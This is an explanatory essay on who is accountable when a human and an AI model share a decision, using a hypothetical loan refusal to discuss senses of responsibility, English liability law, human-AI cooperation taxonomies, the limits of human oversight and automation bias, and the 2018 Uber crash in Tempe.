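# Who is accountable when a human and an AI model share a decision

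## What it means to answer for a decision

When a person and an AI model make a decision together and it goes wrong, somebody has to explain it, put it right and bear the consequences. Working out who that should be has become a practical problem in lending, hiring, medicine and public administration, where staff work with AI models, which are programs that have learned from data to produce scores, recommendations, text or decisions. Sometimes one side advises and the other decides. In other cases both have the power to decide, and a common worry is that nobody is then clearly answerable. That worry is hard to test without first settling what "answerable" means. Lawyers and philosophers use "responsible" in several senses, and a different party can be responsible for the same decision in each sense.

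### The loan case

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) begins with an imagined bank where an internal audit finds that a lending team of an AI model and a human employee has been turning down qualified applicants from a legally protected group. The running example from here on, the loan case, is the same scenario with only one applicant.

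A man with a steady income and a clean repayment record applies for a loan. The bank's model scores his application, a loan officer handles the file, and between them they refuse him although he qualifies. When he complains, he gets three accounts, all of which may be true: the officer says she followed the workflow, the vendor says its model only recommended an outcome, and the bank's compliance staff find no single act in the file that caused the refusal.

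The officer, the bank and the vendor could each answer to the applicant. The bank is the *deployer* because it uses the model in its own work, and the vendor is the *provider* because it developed the system. Real supply chains are longer. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, also lists the firm that prepares the training data, the developer of the underlying model, the software company that builds the model into a product and the company that sells it. These may all be separate businesses in separate countries. In the loan case, "the vendor" stands for all of them except where the difference matters.

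### Role, cause and blame

*Moral Responsibility* (Talbert, 2016) retells the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story about the word "responsible". A ship's captain is responsible for the safety of his passengers. He gets drunk every night and is responsible for the loss of the ship, though he maintains that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors consider him responsible for his actions. A criminal court finds him responsible for negligence, a civil court finds him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he is morally responsible for many deaths. It is easy to miss that these are separate judgments because nearly all of them are about the captain, whereas in the loan case they apply to different parties.

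*Role responsibility* is a duty that comes with a position. The captain has to keep his passengers safe, and the officer has to process applications as the bank instructs. When she responds to the complaint by saying she followed the workflow, she is claiming to have met this duty. She may be right, but that doesn't settle whether anything she did caused the refusal.

That further question concerns *causal responsibility*, or how far a party's action made the difference to the outcome. A storm or a model can have it, and more than one thing can have it at once. In Talbert's version of the shipwreck, the ship would have survived if either the captain had been sober or the weather had been better.

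Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe how an operator's role can differ from her causal contribution. Her employer may give her a duty without the authority to carry it out. She may have the authority but be unable to control the system because it is too opaque. Or she may be free to overrule the machine at any time but, given how the machine and its surroundings behave, hardly ever change what happens. In each situation, they point out, other people may hold her fully legally responsible for an outcome to which she contributed very little.

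*Moral responsibility* concerns whether it is fair to blame or praise someone. A person can cause harm without deserving blame for it. In Talbert's example, a two-year-old who drops and breaks her sibling's new phone should not be blamed, but a seventeen-year-old who smashes it out of envy should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions on which most accounts agree: the person must have had a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, been in a position to know what her action might lead to, and been free to act otherwise. The loan officer has a decent excuse if she could not have known that the score was wrong, or if the bank in practice punished staff who departed from the score. A manager who bought the model without testing it may have no excuse, even though he never saw the file.

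The compliance staff found many contributions to the decision but no decisive one, a situation this literature calls the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Investigators found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, overconfidence in the software and poor follow-up of accident reports, which made it hard to blame any one person. Several people could still have acted differently, so this difficulty doesn't show that nobody was to blame. Similarly, the lack of a single decisive act is weak evidence that the bank's staff and the vendor's staff are all blameless.

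### Accountability and liability

Accountability, unlike role, cause or blame, requires someone to answer to. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same parts in Magna Carta, whose Clause 61 let twenty-five elected barons hear a complaint against the king, demand redress and, if he gave none, enforce it with arms. Kun treats the consequences as essential, so an actor who only explains is not yet accountable, and adds a last step in which the actor changes its behavior. Accordingly, *accountability* here means the duty to explain a decision to others, to correct it and to bear its consequences.

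The same refusal can create several such duties. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) separates who owes the account, who may demand it, what conduct it covers and what follows from it. In the loan case, the officer owes her manager an account of how she handled the file. The bank owes one to the applicant and to its regulator. The vendor may owe one mainly to the bank, under their contract, so the applicant might have no right to question the company whose software scored him.

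*Liability* is narrower. It is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty, for harm or for breaking a rule. An example in Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) shows the step from answering for harm to being liable for it. Suppose I have driven into your parked car. You may demand an explanation before you know whether I did anything wrong. If I swerved to avoid a child, my explanation answers for the damage and frees me from blame, but it would not if I had swerved to avoid a snail. Duff calls the first stage answerability and the second liability, which for him includes moral blame as well as conviction by a court. The same order applies to liability in the legal sense, so the bank has to account for the refusal even if it turns out to have a complete defence.

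A person or organisation can also be liable without being to blame. Under vicarious liability, an employer is normally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Discrimination law can have a similar effect on an individual. The Law Commission notes that a person who relies on a biased system's output may discriminate unlawfully without knowing it.

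In the loan case, different senses of responsibility can apply to different parties. Suppose that the vendor trained the model on faulty records, and that the bank's managers bought it without testing it and gave the officer only a few minutes for each file. The officer has role responsibility for the file, but the main cause of the refusal was the score, and behind it the vendor's training data. Much of the moral blame seems to belong to the managers, who could have tested the model and knew what depended on it. The bank owes the applicant an explanation, and if a court awards him money, the bank will probably pay it and then try to recover it from the vendor. If instead the officer had payslips that plainly contradicted the score, had time to read them, and refused the loan anyway, a good part of the blame would move to her, but the bank would still owe the explanation.

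### Why the model itself cannot answer in law

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, such as owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued. Legislatures and courts can grant it to more or less anything. Companies have it, and the Law Commission notes that temples in India and a river in New Zealand do too. AI systems have not been granted it, so nobody in England and Wales can sue or prosecute a model. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same position in American tort law, the law of civil wrongs: an AI system cannot be a defendant, bear legally relevant fault or compensate a victim.

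People's intuitions about fault do not always match the law. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI, and 36% of them assigned some of the fault to the AI system itself before the researchers told them that it could not bear any. Some proposals would make certain AI systems legal persons. Until a legislature does so, every rule about a shared decision has to hold a human or an organisation accountable, because only they can pay a fine, obey a court order or go to prison.

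There is usually such a party. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) describes how New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall had written code to produce that advice. Three Harvard researchers whom Farrar interviewed or cites still consider this one of the easier kinds of case, because when a low-risk system has a clear owner, the owner is responsible for fixing mistakes and compensating people. The bank's model also has a clear owner, but the difficulty in the loan case is that several parties could be accountable, and each can plausibly blame another.

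The model's lack of legal personality can also make it harder for the applicant to hold anyone liable. The Society for Computers and Law's report *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because the system commits no legal wrong. If the officer's carelessness makes her liable, the bank is liable too. If she was careful and only the model erred, the applicant has to show that the bank or the vendor was itself at fault, or rely on a rule that does not require fault.

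### Negligence, causation and strict liability

Fault in this context mostly means *negligence*. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them a foreseeable kind of harm. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement on how English law applies to AI. It does not bind courts. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the statement concludes that existing principles can generally cope. Careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications are the more likely defendants, while developers of general-purpose models are less exposed to liability when someone else puts their model to an unforeseeable or poorly tested use.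 A loan-scoring model is narrowly targeted, so its vendor is unlikely to benefit much from that last point.

The applicant has a more basic difficulty because he has lost money or an opportunity but has suffered no physical injury. English law allows negligence claims for purely economic harm only where one party has voluntarily assumed a responsibility to the other. Out-Law's *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* reports from the Taskforce's draft that this will generally involve a contract. The applicant may have no contract with the bank that refused him, and he almost certainly has none with the vendor. A discrimination claim or a complaint to a regulator could well be worth more to him than a negligence suit.

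When a claim does proceed, the court applies the *but-for test*, asking whether the loss would have happened but for what the defendant did. If the officer would have approved the loan on an accurate score, and the vendor's carelessness made the score faulty, that carelessness counts as a cause of the refusal. The officer's conduct may count as well, if a proper look at the payslips would have led her to overrule the score. But suppose the officer had made a separate mistake, and either error alone was enough for the bank to refuse the loan. The bank would still have refused if only one of the errors had been avoided, so on a literal reading of the test, neither error caused the refusal.

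English judges can partly address this by applying the principle of material contribution, under which a defendant who added materially to the harm can be liable. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2*, another law firm's commentary, notes that the Taskforce added a discussion of this principle to the final statement. Proof is a separate problem, because the applicant may need expensive experts to establish why the model scored him as it did, and the vendor may withhold the technical details as trade secrets.

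A defendant whose conduct passes the but-for test may still not be liable, since an intervening cause can break the chain between that conduct and the harm. When the vendor says its model "only recommended", it is in effect arguing that the loan officer's decision was such a cause. Freshfields reports the Taskforce's comparison with a knife manufacturer, who is not generally liable when a criminal stabs someone. The argument looks weaker for the vendor because the officer, unlike the criminal, uses the product for exactly the purpose for which it was sold, though how much weaker would depend on how freely she decided.

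*Strict liability* removes the need to prove fault, but it does not help the loan applicant under current English law. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* describes the main statutory example, under which a manufacturer is liable for death, injury or damage to private property caused by a defective product, however careful it was. That rule covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a robot. The loan case involves only software, and losing a loan is not one of the types of harm covered.

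The last few paragraphs concern claims for damages, which a victim brings after the harm and which end in a payment to him if they succeed. A regulator instead sets rules in advance, for instance requiring a bank or a vendor to test a system or keep records of its outputs, and can penalise a breach whether or not anyone has suffered by it. The European Union's AI Act consists largely of such rules. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the Act does not deal with liability in private law. A bank could therefore break a record-keeping rule without wrongly refusing any customer. It could also follow every rule and still turn away a man who qualified, and if he cannot prove negligence or discrimination by anyone, he bears the loss.

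## Two ways for a human and a model to share a decision

The loan case so far leaves open how the bank divided the work. The officer may have signed off on the model's recommendation, the model may have refused the man without her, or the bank may have combined her opinion with the score. Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enable Effective Cooperation Between Humans and NLP Models*, sort arrangements like these into three types. Their survey covers 147 papers, selected from 1,007, on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Much of that research concerns labelling data and searching for information, but the types fit a lending decision reasonably well.

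By their definition, a human and a model cooperate when both take part in deciding a shared task and pursue the same goal, whether or not they communicate. The types of cooperation differ in who "ultimately takes responsibility for the final decision", a phrase that needs some care.

### Hierarchy and equal partnership

In what Huang and colleagues call the assistor-executor framework, the *assistor* supplies information or suggestions and the *executor* makes the final decision. The framework is hierarchical because the executor has the *final say*, the recognised power to settle the decision whatever the assistor recommends. Here "executor" always means the party that decides. In *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), an earlier survey on which Huang and colleagues build, it means an AI agent that carries out a human's instructions.

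In an *equal partnership*, human and model both hold decision power and neither is subordinate. This can take two forms. Under *triage*, the model alone decides some cases and the human alone decides the rest. In a *joint decision*, both judge the same case and a procedure combines their judgments into one outcome.

| Type of cooperation | Roles | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential: one party builds on the other's work | Assistor and executor | The executor, which can be the human or the model |
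| Triage: the parties divide the cases | Equal partners | The human or the model, depending on the case |
| Joint: both parties judge the same case | Equal partners | The human and the model together |

In sequential cooperation, the officer is usually the executor. The model can propose one answer, which she accepts, rejects or amends, or a short list from which she picks. In the loan case, the model recommends refusal, and she looks at the file for a few minutes and refuses. If she had noticed the payslips, she could have approved the loan on her own authority.

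Under triage she might never have had the chance, because the bank would send her only the applications that the model handles badly. This one looks easy, so the model could reject it without her seeing it. Huang and colleagues write that the human is "expected to blindly accept" the model's decisions on its share of the cases.

In a joint decision, she would have rated the applicant herself, and the bank's software would have combined her rating with the model's estimate of his chance of repaying. Even if she had considered him a good risk, the combined score could have fallen below the bank's cut-off. The bank would then have refused him against the judgment of the only person who had looked at his file.

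All these versions can use the same model. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make this point about AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and request, would work at five levels of autonomy when only the user's role changes. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the system's capability. A bank makes a similar decision when it sets up its lending process. Its regulator can ask the managers who made that decision to justify it, even if nobody can explain a particular loan refusal.

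### When the model is the executor

Either the human or the model can be on top in a hierarchy, so a hierarchy does not guarantee human control. In what Huang and colleagues call human-assisted sequential cooperation, people give feedback and the model has final authority. At the middle level that Feng and colleagues describe, for instance, the user is a consultant who can comment and request changes but may be unable to take over the agent's work.

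The human-assisted version is also called "human-in-the-loop", which is confusing because outside the field the phrase tends to suggest that a person is in charge. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, propose "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which the human decides. Their example is a physician who prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury. The software warns her about the diabetes, and she decides whether relieving the pain matters more. They contrast this with a video recommender, which still chooses what to show even though people can correct it. They also count fraud detection as AI-controlled, although a human confirms the suspicious transactions, so on their view a confirmation step is not enough to make the human the decision-maker.

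The human assistor may never see the case. Huang and colleagues include feedback at any stage of a model's life, from preparing the data to evaluating the finished system. Someone who corrected training labels a year before the man applied would seem to count, even if no human ever looked at his file. Huang and colleagues also note that current methods assume human feedback is always accurate and that the model should accept it. It is odd to call the model the executor under those assumptions, because a party that has to take advice does not have the final say in any ordinary sense.

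Some banks already let a model approve or deny loans. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in the United States about the AI systems they use. Four bankers and a loan officer among them work with automated underwriting systems that make this decision. These staff do little that would count even as assisting. Two branch managers described customers who went bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers could tell from experience that the system had missed something, but the system gave them few ways to record the exception or change the result.

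They still had to face the customer. One banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". The loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other denied, and could offer little more than an apology. Lee and colleagues call this pattern *accountability-authority asymmetry*: workers remain accountable for outcomes after the authority to decide has moved to an AI system. Five interviews cannot establish how common it is, but they do show that a bank can leave its staff with one part of accountability, explaining the decision, while giving them almost no power over another, correcting it.

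Even when a human formally makes the final decision, the model may already have determined the outcome for some people. In a hiring example in *Transparency as Answerability* (2026), a manager makes the final choice from a shortlist, but an AI ranking has already excluded other candidates, whom no human ever considers. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) distinguishes formal authority from effective influence, because whoever controls the options can shape a decision without having any right to approve it.

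A bank would have the same split if its model filtered out weak applications before the officer saw the rest. The officer would be the executor for everyone on her list, but the model alone would have decided against anyone it filtered out. It is therefore safer to classify the path each application took than to classify the whole lending system.

### The claim about accountability

Huang and colleagues write that equal partnership makes regulation and accountability more complex because both parties share decision power. In a later paragraph on regulation, they write that "the line of responsibility is blurred" and that it is difficult to determine who is ultimately responsible for what the human and the model do together, especially in an equal partnership. They conclude that the field needs clearer regulation and ethical guidelines.

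The survey gives one reason for this claim but cites no court case, statute or experiment to support it. The references in the paragraph concern public acceptance of autonomous agents and security problems such as hacking. The claim therefore remains untested, though it is reasonable for a survey of technical methods not to pursue it further.

The worry seems to influence how people design these systems. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, similarly divide the field into AI as an advisor, as a peer of equal status and as a decision-maker under human supervision. They describe the advisor role as the most widely used, and give accountability, risk, fairness and ethics as main motives for choosing it.

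The stated reason, that both parties share decision power, does not fit triage well. Huang and colleagues list the final decision-maker under triage as "human or model", as they do for sequential cooperation, and add that the two parties decide independently. If the model refused the applicant, the model clearly made that decision. The human and the model share power over the applications as a whole, but not over this applicant's. Sorting the applications is a further decision, for which someone must also answer. Of the types in the taxonomy, the reason plainly applies only to joint decisions.

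The word "responsibility" is also a problem. According to Huang and colleagues, both parties take responsibility for the output of a joint decision, and under triage each is responsible for its own tasks. Taken literally, this would make the model partly accountable for every joint decision and fully accountable for the cases it handles under triage, although the law cannot hold a model to account. "Takes responsibility for the final decision" makes more sense if it just means "makes the final decision", but then the taxonomy classifies arrangements by who decides and does not settle who is accountable.

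Their formal definition has the same limit. It treats cooperation as an optimisation problem in which the human chooses an action h and the model an action m to maximise a shared measure of success, U(h, m), within the constraints of the task. The formula does not represent who has the final say or who owes anyone an explanation. It also leaves out the applicant, unless the bank counts fair treatment as part of its success.

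*Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* (Engin, 2025) separates these questions. Its framework has one dimension for who decides, another for how much human involvement the process requires and a third for who is answerable, and a system can sit at a different point on each. The interviews by Lee and colleagues illustrate why this is useful, because the system they describe makes the decisions while staff answer to customers. But Engin also presents accountability as a scale from human-dominant to AI-dominant, which brings back the problem of models that "take responsibility". Under present law, no system can be at the AI end of that scale, so changing the arrangement can only move accountability among people and organisations.

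### How much the human can change

A second classification is based on how the human's input can affect the result, regardless of rank. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three set-ups. In *trivial monitoring*, the human can only let the process run or stop it. In *endpoint action*, the machine does its work and the human then makes one choice, which becomes the result. In *involved interaction*, the human and the machine pass the work back and forth, and the human can redirect it at several points.

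They illustrate all these with software that plans a car journey. Under trivial monitoring, the driver enters a destination, the software presents one route, and she takes or ignores it. With endpoint action, she chooses from a list of routes with labels such as "fastest" and "most fuel efficient". In an involved interaction, she might first enter that she wants to visit her sibling. The software asks when she is travelling, what she needs to bring and whether anyone is coming along, and each answer affects what it asks next. It may end by suggesting that she take the train, or travel on a day closer to her sibling's birthday.

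The exact definitions come from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a program can solve. Theorists imagine a program that can consult an *oracle*, a source of answers it does not have to compute. Chiodo and colleagues treat the human as the oracle, without assuming that her answers are correct or even consistent. Their classification uses two kinds of *reduction*, a way of solving one problem by using answers to another.

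Endpoint action has the structure of a *many-one reduction*, in which the program does all its work first, asks the oracle one question and returns the answer unchanged. It may not even turn a yes into a no. If x is the loan application, r(x) is the question the program prepares from it, and f is the officer's judgment, then the outcome is f(r(x)).

In a *Turing reduction*, the program can query an oracle any number of times, choose each query based on earlier answers, and continue computing after the last answer. Involved interaction has this structure, but the program must make more than one query. Under trivial monitoring, the program needs no oracle because it computes the same result whatever the human thinks.

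A question counts only if it is what Chiodo and colleagues call a *real query*, one whose answer changes the set of results the program can still reach. A system that asked the officer ten questions and ignored her answers would still be trivial monitoring. Even real queries can add up to less than they seem to, since a fixed series of twenty yes-or-no questions is roughly equivalent to a single choice from a list of 2^20 (1,048,576) options. Asking the questions is still more practical, because nobody could read such a list.

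In the loan case, a power to stop the process helps the applicant very little. The officer could hold back a refusal or an approval, but the applicant gets no loan either way. With endpoint action, the officer could approve him despite the score. In an involved interaction, the software might ask the officer partway through what information to use in place of a missing credit history, and continue from her answer.

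Which set-up the bank has depends on how the officer uses the score as well as on the system's design. If the officer always passes the score along, endpoint action becomes trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues think this happened at banks that relied heavily on scores from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company.

### Where the two classifications fail to match

The two classifications measure different things, so their categories line up only in part.

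| Who decides | Matching set-up by human input |
|---|---|
| Sequential, human as executor | Endpoint action if she makes one choice at the end; involved interaction if there are several exchanges; trivial monitoring if she can only reject |
| Sequential, model as executor | Involved interaction if she contributes repeatedly; trivial monitoring if she can only stop the process; no match if she contributes once |
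| Triage | Endpoint action for the human's cases; no human input in the model's cases |
| Joint | No match if she gives one rating, which a formula then combines with the score |

The matches are missing because Chiodo and colleagues deliberately leave out set-ups in which the human answers once and the machine then finishes the calculation. They want to study the simplest and the most complicated forms of human input. This leaves out the ordinary joint decision, which is not involved interaction, because the officer gives only one rating, and not endpoint action, because the software then processes that rating. A model that takes one comment from her and then decides is left out for the same reasons.

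Triage causes a different problem. Under triage, the human has no input into the cases the model handles, whereas endpoint action requires the machine to send the human a real query every time. Chiodo and colleagues nevertheless group Active Moderation, a design in which humans take over the tasks that a machine cannot do reliably, with endpoint action and trivial monitoring. By their own definitions, neither label fits the system as a whole.

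The taxonomy of Huang and colleagues also has a gap. They leave for future work what they call collaboration, in which human and model communicate in both directions and decide together. If the two exchange feedback repeatedly but the human keeps the ultimate authority, Huang and colleagues classify the arrangement as an ordinary hierarchy. A loan officer might point out a missing record to the model, get a revised score, question that too and finally refuse the loan. She is then an executor with the final say. Everyone knows that she signed the refusal, but she is also in an involved interaction, where Chiodo and colleagues expect it to be hardest to trace which contribution led to a bad result.

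## When the human has the final say

When the loan officer has the final say and refuses an applicant, the applicant can complain to an identifiable person who could have decided otherwise. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace this idea to debates about autonomous weapons, where the human with the final say over a lethal choice also bears the moral responsibility for it. For civilian uses, they recommend more human control as the risk rises. An AI system may do routine work such as data entry alone and may propose decisions under supervision in moderately risky work such as content moderation, but a human should make the final decision when the risk is high. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) also says that people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard against biased or mistaken automated decisions.

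The argument works only if the officer really could have decided otherwise. Liu and Xu themselves require that human choices shape the outcome, but an officer with the authority to approve a loan may have no way of knowing that she should.

### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, for example, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

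In their model, a superior has the right to choose a project and a subordinate recommends one. She learns enough to choose for herself with probability E, and a higher E costs her more time and effort. He finds a project to recommend with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite, which is worth B to her. If she is not, she approves his recommendation, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well his favourite suits her. Her expected payoff is

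EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of informing herself. The subordinate has real authority in a share (1 − E)e of cases, although she could overrule him in all of them.

Approving without looking is rational here, because an uninformed superior who overruled the recommendation would probably pick something worse. Under the formula, full information is worth B(1 − eα) more to her than no information, before costs, and this gain shrinks as the recommendations improve. If the subordinate always has a recommendation (e = 1) and it is worth 95% of her own best choice on average (α = 0.95), a full investigation gains her only 5% of B.

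In the loan case, the officer is the superior and the model is the subordinate. A model has no interests, so a low α would reflect its errors and not a conflict of aims. The rest applies fairly well. If she properly examines one file in ten, the model has real authority over the other nine. The better the model is on average, the less reason she has to check its decisions, even though only her checking could help an applicant it misjudges.

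Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that give subordinates more real authority. They mention company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved and then have to approve it for lack of time. A bank controls both conditions when it decides how many files an officer gets and how quickly she must close them. A shift in real authority matters less for accountability when the subordinate is a person, whom others can question. When real authority passes to a model, the managers who set the workload are the nearest people who can answer for that shift.

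### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for a person with the final say to have enough real authority to be a safeguard. The person needs the power to intervene, an adequate understanding of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The paper treats each condition as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the context.

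*Power to intervene*, which Sterz and colleagues call causal power, means that the officer's action can make a relevant difference. She needs an approval option that actually releases the loan. If the bank's software sends every override back to the model for a second score, or a manager routinely reverses overrides, she has what they call a pseudo-option. The branch managers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed lacked this power because they could hardly change the system's result. People seem to notice when it is missing. In an experiment with a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one.

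*Understanding*, or epistemic access, means knowing enough about the risk and what would reduce it. The officer has to know that this score conflicts with the payslips, or at least that the model does badly on cases like the applicant's, and that she may approve him anyway. She doesn't have to know how the model computes the score. If the bank shows her the score but hides the payslips two screens away, she has the power to correct the mistake but doesn't know enough to do it.

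*Self-control* means that she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot help letting her mind wander. An officer on her two-hundredth routine file of the day might be in much the same state.

*Fitting intentions* means that the officer wants to reduce the risk she is there to reduce. A prejudiced officer could fail this condition, and so could a decent one who is given the wrong targets. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must prevent unfairness but also invite only the best candidates, and who may therefore hesitate to invite people the system ranks lower. The officer has a similar conflict if the bank judges her by how many of her loans default, because refusing a good applicant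 never adds a default to her record.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible exactly when she has power, understanding and self-control, which are close to the usual conditions for moral responsibility. An officer who has all three and refuses someone out of prejudice is responsible for the refusal, though useless as a safeguard. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading this as a legal test. But if they are right, formal authority alone does not determine who deserves the blame.

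### Whether people catch the model's errors

In the experiment closest to the loan case, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave some of them a system built to be fair and others a generic system that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic one. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but not bias by nationality.

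EU Policy Lab (2024), a European Commission team, reported from the same project that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. The results therefore don't quite fit *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. A person who often overrules a model can still be a poor safeguard if she overrules good and bad advice alike. The team's later summary, EU Policy Lab (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

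Other experiments have found people both accepting wrong AI advice and rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation, and could then revise their answer. They switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% to 9.0% of cases, depending on the sample. In both groups, rejecting correct advice was significantly more common than accepting incorrect advice. The design may have kept automation bias low, because participants answered before seeing the recommendation. It also could not detect errors in which a machine fails to flag a problem and the person misses it too.

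The effort of correcting an AI system also affects whether people do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions attributed to an AI system when a correction took extra work, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Many workplaces require similar extra work. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that staff who disagree with the system have to explain themselves to the team, so that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A bank that asks for a written reason only when the officer departs from the score also makes disagreeing harder than agreeing, probably to make her more careful.

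Wrong AI suggestions can badly mislead even skilled professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were staged, and few products in use would be wrong that often, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to what would happen in hospitals. The test does show that expertise can reduce the effect without removing it.

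The opposite problem appeared in a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Physicians with access to a language model had a median diagnostic score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access, but most of that advantage did not carry over to the final decisions of the physicians who had access to it.

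*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Several of the nine used online workers paid by the task, who had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing work like their own. Three studies with such experts did find bias, but their evidence was much weaker. This is a good reason not to apply results from paid online workers directly to a bank's loan officers. It is less reassuring given the Italian and German professionals, many of whom make lending or hiring decisions for a living.

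The evidence on time pressure is thinner. Sterz and colleagues argue that a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, or even to press the button, but they do not measure the effect. The experiment on data labels is about effort, which is related to time pressure but different. An officer with three minutes per file probably catches fewer errors than one with twenty, though none of these studies shows by how much.

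*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to make pretrial decisions from case files, with and without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make people more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions. A 2018 field study by Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back towards their earlier habits, so a test in a tool's first month may not show how people will use it later.

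### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. An automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. She had the final say because she could steer or brake at any moment. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

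| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 45 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and predicts that she will stay out of the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Predicts that she will be partly in the car's path and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
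| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and begins a one-second delay before acting | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds a warning and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. By the time it predicted a collision, avoiding her required harder braking than its limits allowed. Uber had designed it not to brake hard in that situation, even to soften the impact, and relied on the operator to intervene. The warning gave the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, in which the car travelled about 12 feet.

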